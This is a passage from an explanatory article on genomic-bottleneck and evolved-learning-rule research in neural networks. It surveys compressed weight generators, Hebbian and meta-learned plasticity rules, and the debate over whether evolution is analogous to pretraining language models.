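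In these image experiments, the small genome passed on knowledge, some of it general enough to speed up the learning of a related task. It did not pass on a better way of learning, since every p-network used the same training procedure, which the genome could not alter. The objective also counted only mistakes made before training. The experiments are therefore a counterexample to the idea that a genome too small to list a network's connections must pass on only ways of learning. They don't show whether evolution would favour knowledge or ways of learning if a genome could carry either.

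### Video games and a simulated cheetah

Animals rarely receive labelled examples, so Shuvaev and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, the p-network chooses among nine actions based on the pixels on the screen. With a genome 492 times smaller than the network, it scored almost as high in its first game as a fully trained network, and scores stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression. Results were similar for Space Invaders.

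These ratios are less impressive than they look, because a network with random weights already scores about half as much on BeamRider as a trained one. The genome therefore had less to pass on than it did with digits.

The hardest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns reward for running forwards and loses reward for using force. Its p-network has only 6,092 parameters. At 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran nearly as well on its first attempt as it ever would, and greater compression reduced this initial performance only modestly.

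Cheetahs that started from random weights often found odd ways to move, such as tumbling on their heads or gliding on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Cheetahs with a compressed genome ran normally. Shuvaev and colleagues infer that compression acted as a regulariser, making it harder to encode a solution that relies on quirks of the simulator.

They checked this by raising gravity by 50 per cent. Both kinds of cheetah did badly at first, but the ones with a compressed genome recovered within several hundred attempts. Those with a direct copy of an uncompressed network took much longer, apparently because they had to abandon tricks, such as sliding, that no longer worked.

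This is the best evidence in the study that a small genome can make an animal more adaptable, as Zador suggested. But the learning curves come from only four training runs, and the comparison was with cheetahs that had learned bad habits rather than with new cheetahs. The alternating training could also have contributed to the normal gait, since it repeatedly restarts the p-network from a simplified version of itself.

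| Task | Parameters in the p-network | Compression | Before training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | 492-fold | close to the trained score | about twice the random score |
| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

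### What the artificial genome gets for free

The biggest difference from biology is that, at the end of each lifetime, the g-network is trained on the weights the p-network has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after the discredited theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. They argue that the effect resembles Darwinian evolution, because animals that quickly learn something useful leave more offspring, and over many generations selection can make the behaviour inborn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. But natural selection finds useful mutations by trial and error, whereas the algorithm calculates which way to adjust every parameter.

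With CIFAR-10 the learned weights even bypassed the bottleneck for a while. Early g-networks generated such poor weights that the p-networks could not learn from them at all. The researchers therefore mixed the generated weights *Ŵ* with the learned weights *W* from the previous round:

*W*ₙ = *ε*ₙ*W*ₙ₋₁ + (1 − *ε*ₙ)*Ŵ*ₙ₋₁, where *ε*ₙ = e^(−*n*/20)

In the first few rounds, nearly everything came from the learned weights. By round 100, more than 99 per cent came from the genome, so the final results are a fair test of what the genome holds. But nothing in nature could have supported the early generations with learned weights in this way.

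The parameter count also leaves out the p-network's architecture. The researchers chose the number of layers, the number of units in each and how they connect. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023), LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, has 61,706 parameters but would have 423,038 if each position had its own weights. The architecture therefore provides a nearly sevenfold compression and builds in the assumption that a feature is worth detecting wherever it appears.

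The pixel labels also supply some knowledge that the g-network doesn't have to store. They use the Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit, so neighbouring pixels have similar labels. A g-network can easily give similar weights to pixels with similar labels, which suits images.

Some of the compression is possible because the original networks have more weights than they need. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that pruning, which deletes unimportant weights, can often remove 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss in performance.

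All the compression ratios are far below the roughly 400,000-fold that Koulakov estimates for the cortex. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's account of the work, he says that technology cannot yet match it. The ratio by itself is easy to increase, though. A g-network needs only enough inputs to tell neurons apart, and each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible labels. For 10 billion neurons, a label needs 34 digits and a pair needs 68. With the same inner layers as before, the g-network would have

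(68 × 30 + 30) + 310 + 11 = 2,391 parameters,

and it could generate a weight for each of 10²⁰ pairs of neurons. A network built this way would almost certainly be useless. What nobody has shown is that a genome can produce anything like the abilities of a large brain at such a ratio, and in the digit task accuracy had already dropped from 94 to 79 per cent by 1,038-fold.

### Earlier indirect encodings

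Researchers generated large networks from small descriptions long before the term "genomic bottleneck" was in use. Some evolved these descriptions by mutation and selection, without calculating gradients.

The starting point was NEAT, a method from 2002 that evolves a network's connections and weights together. It is a direct encoding, in which each gene specifies one connection, so the genome grows with the network. HyperNEAT, from 2009, is an indirect encoding, which stores a procedure for generating the weights. As *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) explains, the experimenter gives every neuron a position, and a small evolved network turns the positions of two neurons into a weight:

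*w* = *f*(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂)

If *f* depends only on the distance between the two points, for instance, every neuron gets the same pattern of connections to its surroundings. The same *f* also works for any number of neurons, because an experimenter can place them more densely and use *f* to compute the additional weights. Shuvaev and colleagues' g-network has the same basic design but uses binary labels instead of coordinates.

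Hypernetworks, which David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le introduced in 2016, brought the idea into mainstream machine learning. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) describes them as a generalisation of HyperNEAT that can be trained with gradients. The form of hypernetwork that Shuvaev and colleagues discuss stores a short description of every neuron, so it grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Their own network can grow much more slowly, in proportion to the number of digits in a neuron's label.

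In 2019 Adam Gaier and Ha studied a different question, how much a network can do without specific weights. They searched for architectures that perform a task even when their weights are random. All the useful information in such a network is in which units connect, which Shuvaev and colleagues' genomes don't have to encode because it is supplied to them.

### Genomes made of cell types and genes

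Later models use genomes that more closely resemble biological ones. Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass (2022), whose work Granier and colleagues describe, evolved the probabilities that neurons of one type connect to nearby neurons of another. Their networks used spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real ones do. Some networks could carry out basic computations or control movement without learning, although the genome left individual connections to chance.

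Barabási and colleagues instead adapted the model that had earlier recovered wiring rules from the worm. Their weights are

*W* = *X*₁*OX*₂ᵀ

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ hold the gene activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and *O* again holds the rules. This time the researchers adjusted the gene activity and the rules until the wiring could recognise digits.

The first version saved little space. On a one-layer network with 7,840 weights, five genes gave just over 80 per cent accuracy but needed half as many parameters as the network. Matching the network's full 93 per cent accuracy took nine genes and 90 per cent as many parameters. Most of these parameters recorded the activity of every gene in every input neuron.

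The second version placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's activity fade with distance from a centre, much like the gradients that guide axons from the eye. A gene's activity in a neuron is e^(−(*d*/*σ*)²), where *d* is the distance from the centre and *σ* sets how far the gene's influence extends. Each gene now needs only three numbers per grid, two for its centre and one for *σ*, however many neurons the grid contains. With *G* genes and *L* grids, the total is

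*G*² + 3*GL*

so ten genes and two grids take 160 numbers. On a two-layer network with about 622,000 weights, Barabási and colleagues report over 80 per cent accuracy at roughly 4,000-fold compression, which amounts to a genome of about 156 numbers. They compare this with the 79 per cent that Shuvaev and colleagues got at 1,038-fold.

They also tried a generic method that builds the weights from randomly chosen patterns, with no genes or gradients. On the two-layer network it did about as well for the same number of parameters. This suggests that the digit task is easy to encode, and that successful 1,000-fold or 4,000-fold compression is weaker evidence for the merits of a particular artificial genome than it first appears.

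Unlike Shuvaev and colleagues, they discard the weights after every batch of images and adjust only the genes, so no p-network's learning passes to the next generation. They still use gradients to work out how to change each gene, which evolution cannot do.

### A generator for working memory

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tested a small generator on tasks that, unlike recognising a picture, require memory of earlier inputs. The network receives a stream of zeros and ones. In one task it indicates whether the latest digit matches the one *n* steps earlier, and in the other whether the last *n* digits contain an odd or even number of ones. It must do this for every *n* from 2 up to some limit *N*.

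The network grew as the task got harder. A module of 20 to 80 neurons first learned the version with *n* = 2. The researchers then froze its internal connections, added an identical copy and trained the enlarged network on *n* = 3, and so on. For the connections from each module to the next, they compared training every weight directly with training a g-network to produce each weight from the index numbers of the two neurons and the module.

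Direct training needs *M*² new weights for each added module of *M* neurons, or 6,400 for a module of 80. The g-network needs only ten numbers to describe the new module. It therefore solved equally hard tasks with far fewer trained parameters, and the advantage was greatest with large modules.

The g-network also produced more repetitive wiring. The correlation between the connections of different modules was 0.67 to 0.90 with the g-network, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 with direct training. Evidently the task didn't require each module to have its own wiring, and direct training had found a needlessly complicated solution.

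Hamidi and colleagues then randomly disturbed the finished connections. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks kept significantly more of their accuracy, while larger modules were robust under either method. The researchers applied disturbances of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, whose weights differ in size. If the generated weights were larger, the disturbances would have been proportionally smaller, which could explain part of the result.

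This model doesn't measure innate performance, because the connections that read out the answers learn at the same time as the g-network. It resembles an animal that gets a working memory from its genome and learns from experience how to use it. Hamidi and colleagues also trained the g-network with gradients, and found that some g-networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random initial values.

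### Brains that work while they grow

All these models produce a finished network in one step, but a young animal has to feed and escape while its brain is still growing. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, adapted HyperNEAT to this problem by giving the generator the animal's age as an extra input, so that the same generator produces different wiring at each age. They evolved the generator by mutation and selection, which avoids the Lamarckian shortcut.

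The simulated animals either turned to follow moving stripes, as young zebrafish do, or swam towards a light. Generators that had evolved with only the youngest brain or only the mature brain generally failed at other ages. Selecting at three ages was often enough to produce good behaviour throughout growth, including at ages not used in selection. The wiring changed considerably as the animals grew, but their behaviour stayed much the same.

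Fehrman and colleagues fixed in advance when each neuron appears, where it sits and how quickly it responds, so their genome does not have to encode the growth itself. Other models include growth. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), a single cell divides and its descendants send out axons along chemical gradients. The example it illustrates has 7 neurons and 13 connections after 200 steps, far fewer than a brain has.

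### Selecting for fast learning

If Shuvaev and colleagues' genomes came to carry task knowledge because mistakes were counted before training, then counting mistakes after some training should change what the genomes carry. Barabási and colleagues tried this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network is given one example each of five characters, makes two small adjustments to its weights, and then has to sort new examples of the same five. The outer loop adjusts the genome to improve the result after those two steps. They tested the genome on characters that had not been used to adjust it, so it could not have stored their shapes.

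A network whose starting weights came from a genome ten times smaller than itself scored 90.5 per cent, slightly better than the 89.5 per cent for a network with uncompressed starting weights. At 25-fold compression the score was 89.3 per cent, and at 1,000-fold, using the version with gene gradients, it was 83.2 per cent. The uncompressed network got worse if its outer loop ran too long, but the compressed ones did not. A small genome can therefore pass on a readiness to learn. But compression improved the score by only one percentage point, and the outer loop also tuned how fast different parts of the network learn, which is already a simple form of inherited learning rule.

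Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, ran a more Darwinian version. Each network in a population trained briefly, and its score after training determined whether it had offspring. The offspring inherited their parent's weights from before that training, with small random changes, so what a network learned could affect how many descendants it had but was not copied into them.

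In one task, the network had to learn facts, such as that a canary can sing and fly. After 4,000 generations, networks were no better at the task before training than when evolution began. But they needed 148 epochs of training to master it, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse with CIFAR-10, where performance before training improved and the rate of learning stayed the same.

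The result is suggestive, but the genome was a complete list of weights, so there was no bottleneck. The networks also evolved and learned on the same facts, so they may have inherited information about those facts that didn't yet show in their answers. One *eLife* reviewer suspected that evolution had merely made the network's internal descriptions of the items more distinct, which would make any later sorting easier. Another wanted a comparison with networks that simply alternate short bouts of training with random changes, to see how much selection had contributed. The journal judged the evidence incomplete.

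Granier and colleagues went a step further and searched for wiring that makes learning possible in the first place. Their genome says which cell types connect, and by which kind of projection, within an area of cortex and between areas. Consider a model with 10 areas, 10 cell types in each and 100 neurons of each type, or 10,000 neurons altogether. A yes-or-no table of all pairs of neurons takes 100 million bits. Recording one of four kinds of projection for each pair of types in each pair of areas takes 20,000. If every pair of areas follows one of four standard plans, the genome needs only

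4 × 10² × 2 + 10² × 2 = 1,000 bits.

The paper prints higher totals at each stage, but these are the ones that its inputs give.

They then evolved such genomes for a much smaller network with two cell types, testing 32 at a time. Each genome built a network that trained on 10,000 examples of a simple sorting task. The researchers kept the best genome and created new competitors by random mutation. The search produced a circuit that performs backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. When the researchers built a larger network with this circuit and trained it on a million examples, it reached 96 per cent accuracy, about as good as a conventional network.

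The winning genome contains a plan for a network that can learn the weights for the task, but not the weights themselves. Granier and colleagues helped the search a lot, though, by fixing the order in which signals travel and supplying two neuron models and two kinds of connection, one of which already included a rule for changing with experience. They chose these parts knowing that backpropagation could be built from them.

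## Evolving small learning rules instead of weights

The compressed genomes of Shuvaev and colleagues gave networks a head start but did not make them learn faster, and the genomes did not control the training procedure. Other researchers have tried the opposite arrangement, in which networks begin each lifetime with random weights and the genome holds only the rule for changing them. Such a network can do nothing useful at first, so any later ability must come from the rule, experience, or both.

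### A learning rule in 35 bits

In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), David Chalmers tested whether evolution could discover a learning rule from scratch. His networks had two to seven inputs and a single output. The largest had eight weights, one for each input and one to set the threshold.

The change in a weight could depend on four quantities available at that connection: the activity of the input (*a*), the activity of the output (*o*), the correct output (*t*) and the current weight (*w*). The genome supplied the coefficients in

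Δ*w* = *k*₀(*k*₁*w* + *k*₂*a* + *k*₃*o* + *k*₄*t* + *k*₅*wa* + *k*₆*wo* + *k*₇*wt* + *k*₈*ao* + *k*₉*at* + *k*₁₀*ot*)

Five bits encoded *k*₀, which scales the whole rule. Three bits encoded each of the other ten coefficients, which could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. The rule took 35 bits in total, and every connection followed it.

Chalmers wrote 30 small classification tasks, such as reporting whether the fifth input was on or recognising one particular pattern. Each evolutionary run used 20 of them, chosen at random. For every task, a network started with random weights, typically trained on the examples ten times and was then tested on them. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Populations of 40 genomes evolved for 1,000 generations through selection, mutation and the exchange of bits between pairs.

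The best rules from ten runs scored between 79 and 98 per cent, with an average of 92.3. Two of the runs produced a rule of the form

Δ*w* = *ca*(*t* − *o*)

where *c* is a positive constant. This is the delta rule, which engineers already used. The predictor that learned to expect a flinch at the word "spider" used the same rule.

Chalmers made the discovery fairly easy by choosing a formula that could express the delta rule. About one in 1.5 million of the possible genomes encodes the rule at some learning rate. A run tried at most 40,000 genomes, so picking them at random would have found the rule in fewer than 3 per cent of runs, whereas evolution found it in about 20 per cent.

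Chalmers tested the evolved rules on the ten tasks left out of each run to see whether they were general. They scored 91.9 per cent, almost the same as on the tasks used to evolve them. But when evolution used only one task, the rules averaged 89.7 per cent on that task and 53 per cent on new ones. It took about ten tasks to evolve rules that worked as well on new tasks as on the ones used in evolution.

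The genome was 35 bits long in every case, so its size can't explain the difference. Eight weights at four bits each would have fitted in the same space, but no single set of weights could have served 20 different tasks, so the variety of tasks made learning worthwhile.

When a learning rule has evolved on only one task, Chalmers regards it as a developmental process for an innate ability, even though it works by changing weights in response to examples. This is a small, concrete case of Jan's objection to Byrnes that inheriting a learning rule can amount to inheriting its result.

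### A separate rule for every connection

The delta rule needs to know the correct output, which animals are rarely told. Hebbian rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, need only the activity of the two neurons that a connection joins. A general version is

Δ*w* = *η*(*Ax*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + *Bx*ᵢ + *Cx*ⱼ + *D*)

where *x*ᵢ is the activity of the sending neuron, *x*ⱼ is the activity of the receiving neuron and *η* sets the speed of learning. *A* determines how much the weight changes when both neurons are active. *B* and *C* give the effect of each neuron separately, and *D* is a constant drift.

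Suppose that *η* = 0.1, *A* = 1, *B* = −0.25, *C* = 0.2 and *D* = −0.1, and that the weight is 0.30. If the sender's activity is 0.8 and the receiver's is 0.5, then

Δ*w* = 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.02

and the weight rises to 0.32. If the receiver had been silent, the change would have been 0.1 × (−0.2 − 0.1) = −0.03, and the weight would have fallen to 0.27. With these coefficients, connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together and weaker when the sender is active alone.

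Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved a separate set of these five coefficients for every connection. One of their networks, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot, started each lifetime with random weights that then changed at each of 1,000 time steps. In each generation, the researchers tested hundreds of slightly altered versions of the rules and shifted the coefficients towards those that made the robot walk further. The robot received no information about how far it had walked.

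The rules changed random weights into ones that made the robot walk within 30 to 80 time steps. When the researchers set a third of the weights to zero, the network recovered in a few time steps. They evolved the rules on a normal robot and on one with a damaged right front leg, then tested them on a robot with a damaged left front leg.

| Robot | Distance with Hebbian rules | Distance with fixed weights |
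|---|---|---|
| Normal (used in evolution) | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged (used in evolution) | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged (new) | 452 | 68 |

Learning made the robot slower in familiar conditions but much better at coping with the new injury. But the figures come from the best robots of a single evolutionary run, and results with the new injury varied a lot. In a car-racing game, networks with Hebbian rules scored 872 on new tracks, compared with 711 for networks with fixed weights.

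These experiments had no bottleneck, because the learning rules took five times as many numbers to specify as the weights would. The robot's network has 12,288 connections, and its rules take 61,440 numbers. The part of the racing network that learns has 91,328 weights, and its rules take 456,640 numbers. By the same method, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would have to inherit 5 × 10¹⁴ numbers.

With so many numbers, a rule can also replace a stored weight. If *A*, *B* and *C* are zero, *D* pushes the weight steadily up or down whatever the robot senses. Evolution could therefore tune thousands of rules individually to produce much the same network in every lifetime, which would be closer to growing a circuit than to learning one.

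### Sharing rules between connections

Najarro and Risi, who ran the robot experiment, and Rasmus Berg Palm suspected that this was happening. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020), they predicted that networks with fewer rules would adapt better to new conditions. They made connections share a pool of rules, and evolution had to find both the rules and which one each connection should use.

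Sharing learning rules between connections failed in both tasks. For the walking robot, the shared pools ranged from 384 rules down to one. The normal robot walked 928 units when every connection had its own rule, but between −1 and 3 units when connections shared rules. In the racing game, sharing rules reduced the score from 674 to 6.

Palm and colleagues attributed the problem to the evolutionary search. Evolution can't improve a rule much until suitable connections use it, but it can't select those connections until the rule does something useful. The assignments of rules to connections hardly changed during evolution. A better optimisation method raised the walking distance to 555 with 96 shared rules, still well short of 928.

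That explanation may be incomplete, because the robot also failed to walk with only one rule, when there were no assignments to find. A single rule that never receives a reward may carry too little information about walking, although the researchers did not try the better optimisation method with one rule. The test also limited the number of rules but not the size of the genome, which needed 12,288 × 96, or about 1.2 million, numbers to represent the assignments to 96 rules.

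Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, had more success by starting with one rule per connection. During evolution, they periodically merged rules that had become similar, which reduced 12,288 rules to 384. The merged rules worked better than the originals on robot bodies not used during evolution. Networks that had only 500 rules from the start did worse, so it seems easier to shrink a working set of rules than to find a small set directly.

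A network with fixed weights and added noise did about as well as the merged rules on the 30 new bodies. They are therefore evidence that a smaller genome can make a learning robot more robust, but not that the robustness required learning.

The saving is also smaller than it appears. Merging cut the coefficients from 61,440 to 1,920, which take less than 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. But the genome must also record which of the 384 rules each connection uses. That takes about 8.6 bits per connection, or another 13 kilobytes for all 12,288. The whole genome is therefore about 21 kilobytes, a little less than half the 49 kilobytes that the network's weights would take at the same precision.

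### Building rules from neurons

A genome can avoid that record by calculating each connection's rule. Risi and Stanley (2010), in *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules*, had already proposed encoding the rules as a pattern across the network. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, used a simpler method, in which each coefficient is the product of a number that belongs to the sending neuron and a number that belongs to the receiving one:

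*A*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ

For example, if the sender's number is 0.5 and the receiver's is −2, *A* is −1 for the connection between them. The other three coefficients are calculated the same way. A layer that connects *n* neurons to *m* neurons needs 4(*n* + *m*) numbers for its rules instead of 4*nm*.

Their network had 15 inputs and 64 neurons that also connected to one another. Separate rules for its 5,056 changeable connections would take 20,224 numbers, while the decomposed rules take 828. Including the parts that don't learn, the genome had 1,347 numbers. It controlled 5,120 values that changed during a lifetime, so here fewer numbers were inherited than learned.

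Wang and colleagues tested the networks in randomly generated mazes. An agent could see only the squares next to it and had eight attempts to reach a goal at an unknown position. Unlike the walking robot, it received its latest reward as an input. One artificial neuron, modelled on dopamine neurons, also adjusted how much all the connections in a layer could change. Removing this neuron noticeably worsened performance.

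In 9-by-9 mazes, the best agent was a standard recurrent network, which has fixed weights and remembers through its ongoing activity. In 15-by-15 and 21-by-21 mazes, the agents with decomposed rules did better. The recurrent network stopped improving after about three attempts, while the learning agents kept improving for longer. But the recurrent network could hold only 128 values in memory, while the learning agents could hold 5,120, so its larger genome of 20,805 inherited numbers may have had little to do with its poorer performance.

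A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same 5,120 changeable values but a separate rule for every connection. Agents with decomposed rules matched or beat these too, with about a fifteenth as many inherited numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller set may have been easier to optimise, since separate rules can in principle do everything that decomposed ones can. If so, the bottleneck helped evolution find a good rule, which is a different benefit from making the rule more general.

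Halving the number of neurons shrank the decomposed version's genome further, to 707 inherited numbers, and made it perform much worse. The halving also reduced the changeable values from 5,120 to 1,536, so it is unclear which reduction caused the drop in performance.

Even decomposed rules would not fit in the human genome if each neuron had its own. A neuron that both sends and receives signals needs eight numbers, so 10¹¹ neurons would need 8 × 10¹¹ numbers, more than a hundred times the number of bits in the genome. If all neurons of the same type shared a rule, the rules would fit easily, since 5,000 types would need 40,000 numbers, or 160 kilobytes at four bytes each.

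### One program for all connections

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, returned to a single rule for every connection, but one much more elaborate than Chalmers's. They replaced each weight with a tiny recurrent network. These networks share the same set of about 2,400 parameters, but each has its own memory. Together the memories hold about 257,200 values, more than a hundred times the number of shared parameters.

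The tiny networks pass messages forwards with information about the image and backwards with information about the error. The shared parameters therefore determine both how a connection transmits signals and how it learns.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber first trained the shared parameters to imitate backpropagation, using only digits. The resulting system could learn to recognise digits with 90 per cent accuracy and pictures of clothing with 80 per cent. It scored slightly lower with an extra layer, and ordinary gradient descent, which uses backpropagation to adjust the weights, did better. But the result shows that a small set of shared parameters can hold a rough version of a general learning algorithm.

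They then evolved a rule without any algorithm to copy. Each lifetime began with random memories and lasted 500 different images of digits, and evolution favoured parameters that led to fewer mistakes. The resulting rule learned digits faster than gradient descent did when both saw one image at a time. It also learned to recognise clothing, although its final accuracy was somewhat lower. An ordinary recurrent network trained in the same way did well with digits but poorly with clothing.

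The evolved rule could also learn a task unrelated to images, which was to classify sets of random numbers by whether they added up to more or less than zero. When it misclassified an example, it nearly always gave the right answer the next time, whereas gradient descent was still making many mistakes after 20 examples.

This rule can encode very little knowledge of digits. Every connection has the same parameters and a random starting memory, so the genome cannot encode a difference between a pixel in the middle of the image and one in the corner. In several experiments, the researchers also scrambled the pixels with a new random transformation for each lifetime. Shuvaev and colleagues' digit genome, by contrast, slightly slowed learning on clothing images.

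Besides changing the number of parameters, sharing meant that the rule did not depend on the order of its inputs. Kirsch and Schmidhuber accept that other ways of restricting the parameters might generalise as well. The evolved rule tended to stop improving too early, and conventional training on large batches of data still gave better final results.

### Work since 2025

The most successful learned rules now handle much harder tasks, but their designers have mostly aimed for performance rather than a small genome. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes DiscoRL, a system that learns a rule for how an agent should learn from rewards. That rule matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari games and two other collections of game environments.

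*GREMLIN* (2026) used the DiscoRL method to test how much the rule depends on the games it was trained on. The researchers trained a rule on 16 artificial environments generated by random neural networks instead of on games made by people. The resulting rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 test games. This suggests that a rule can improve without training on the kind of game it is later used for, though it is unclear whether longer training would make it competitive with the best rules.

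*Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (Proroković, 2026) describes a closer successor to Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system. The network is a grid of 64 identical cells, each with its own memory, that exchange signals with their neighbours. During a new task, only the memories change, following the delta rule. Training used groups of related photographs, such as five kinds of fish, and the tests used entirely different groups, including insects and people.

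After one pass through 2,500 labelled photographs, accuracy on new photographs rose from 20 per cent (chance) to 48.2 per cent. A similar network, trained from scratch on each task with backpropagation, reached 54.4 per cent. The system learns new categories well, but it inherits 141,793 parameters, more than twice the 65,536 values its memories hold. Some of those parameters detect visual features, so the network probably inherits some knowledge of images along with its way of learning.

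*Architecture Generalization with MetaNCA* (Barot, Berenberg and Khajehabdollahi, 2026) shows that a rule for changing weights need not involve learning. Its rule repeatedly adjusts each weight according to the weights around it. Ten rounds can turn a random network into one that recognises digits or photographs, even if the rule has never built that layout before. The largest networks have about 2 million parameters. The rule receives no images while it changes the weights, so any information about digits in the finished network must come from the rule. The rule can build new architectures, but it has not been shown to work on new tasks.

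*Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) applies Hebbian rules to more complicated robots than the four-legged one. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) adds them to transformers, whose connections can then change while the network processes a sequence. It compares models with the same number of parameters, so it does not test whether a smaller genome would help.

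Adding a learning rule does not always help. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), evolution alone could solve an easy control task. On a harder one, small changes to the weights during a lifetime helped, but large ones made performance worse. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* added two numbers for learning to a genome of 54. The two numbers evolved to different values for balancing a pole and for swinging a jointed arm, and in at least one comparison they slowed the search without improving the result.

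### When fewer inherited numbers helped

| Experiment | Inherited numbers | Values that change in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | 11 (35 bits) | up to 8 |
| Najarro and Risi, walking robot | 61,440 | 12,288 |
| Pedersen and Risi | 1,920, plus a record of which connection uses which rule | 12,288 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,347 | 5,120 |
| Kirsch and Schmidhuber | about 2,400 | about 257,200 |
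| Proroković | 141,793 | 65,536 |

Reducing the number of inherited parameters improved performance in new conditions when evolution could still find a good rule and the network still had many values to change. Merging rules and decomposing them both met these conditions. Evolution failed to find good shared rules in Palm and colleagues' work, and Wang and colleagues' smallest networks may have had too few values to change. A small genome did not guarantee general learning, because Chalmers's 35 bits could just as well encode a rule that worked for only one task.

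All the rules that passed through a real bottleneck did so on very small problems. A lifetime consisted of 500 small images, 1,000 time steps of walking or at most 1,600 moves through mazes. For every changeable value in Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system, a fruit fly has about 60 connections between neurons and a human brain has roughly 400 million synapses. An animal also has to learn many different things in one lifetime without forgetting what it learned before, which Wang and colleagues list among the problems they have yet to test.

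## Whether evolution should count as pretraining

People who hear and read about 2,000 words an hour take in roughly 200 million by adulthood, according to Patel in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). Developers train the leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or word fragments), something like 100,000 times as much language as a person has taken in by then.

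Some people object that this comparison leaves out evolution. A language model starts from random weights, while a newborn's brain grows from instructions that selection has revised for hundreds of millions of years. If pretraining only supplies what evolution already gave the brain, the gap is weak evidence that brains learn better than models. If evolution explains little of the gap, there may be a much better way to learn that AI researchers haven't found.

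### What evolution is supposed to have supplied

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". He meant that it is a practical substitute for evolution, which nobody knows how to rerun. Training a network to imitate internet documents also gives it a lot of built-in knowledge and ability, and developers can then train it further with rewards. As an example of what evolution builds in, he cited the newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. He took this to mean that evolution can encode a neural network's weights in DNA, though he had "no idea how that works".

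Patel replied that DNA has no room for a brain's weights, so evolution must have found the algorithm that learns them. Karpathy mostly agreed that the genome must encode some learning algorithms. But he thinks pretraining also produces such algorithms, because it gives a model both knowledge and circuits for solving problems and learning. He calls these circuits a "cognitive core". He suspects that models rely too heavily on their knowledge, and would like researchers to remove some of it and keep the core. In his view, evolution and pretraining both produce a core, but pretraining adds far more facts. The zebra also fits this view, since compact wiring rules can produce an animal that runs at birth.

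Zador's "supervised evolution" is close to Karpathy's position, but Zador notes that engineers adapting a trained network to a new task usually start from all or most of its weights, while a genome passes on much less. He thinks this may favour more generic rules.

Marblestone doubts that evolution gave the cortex much pretraining. He told Patel that the results of evolution are encoded in innate behaviours and in cost functions, which set the goals of learning. Different cost functions might switch on in different areas at different ages, forming an inherited curriculum. If so, evolution is like the engineering work of designing a training run, and the run itself takes place in childhood. Patel takes much the same view in a 2026 essay.

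Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, tried to separate the two kinds of inheritance by asking how old each skill is. In November 2025 he told Patel that evolution could explain why people see and move so well, because their ancestors needed those abilities for hundreds of millions of years. He recalled that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for selection to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people's advantage in learning is more fundamental than a complicated prior.

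This is a good argument against an inherited prior about programming. But the advantage could still have come from evolution, because people would inherit a better learning method too. Sutskever also listed language as a recent skill, though less firmly, but Zador suggests that inborn circuits in the brain's language areas help children learn words and grammar quickly.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the other half of the analogy. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he denied that pretraining gives a model a prior. He argued that a prior is an initial belief about what is true or what to do, so it makes sense only where later events can prove it wrong. He thinks a model that imitates people has no goal, so there is no right answer to check its output against. He said little about evolution, but it meets his standard better than pretraining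 does, because animals whose behavior suits their environment badly leave fewer young. His objection has less force once developers train the model further with rewards. Patel points out in his essay that this training works only if the model already has some chance of finding the right answer. Pretraining serves as a prior here by raising that chance.

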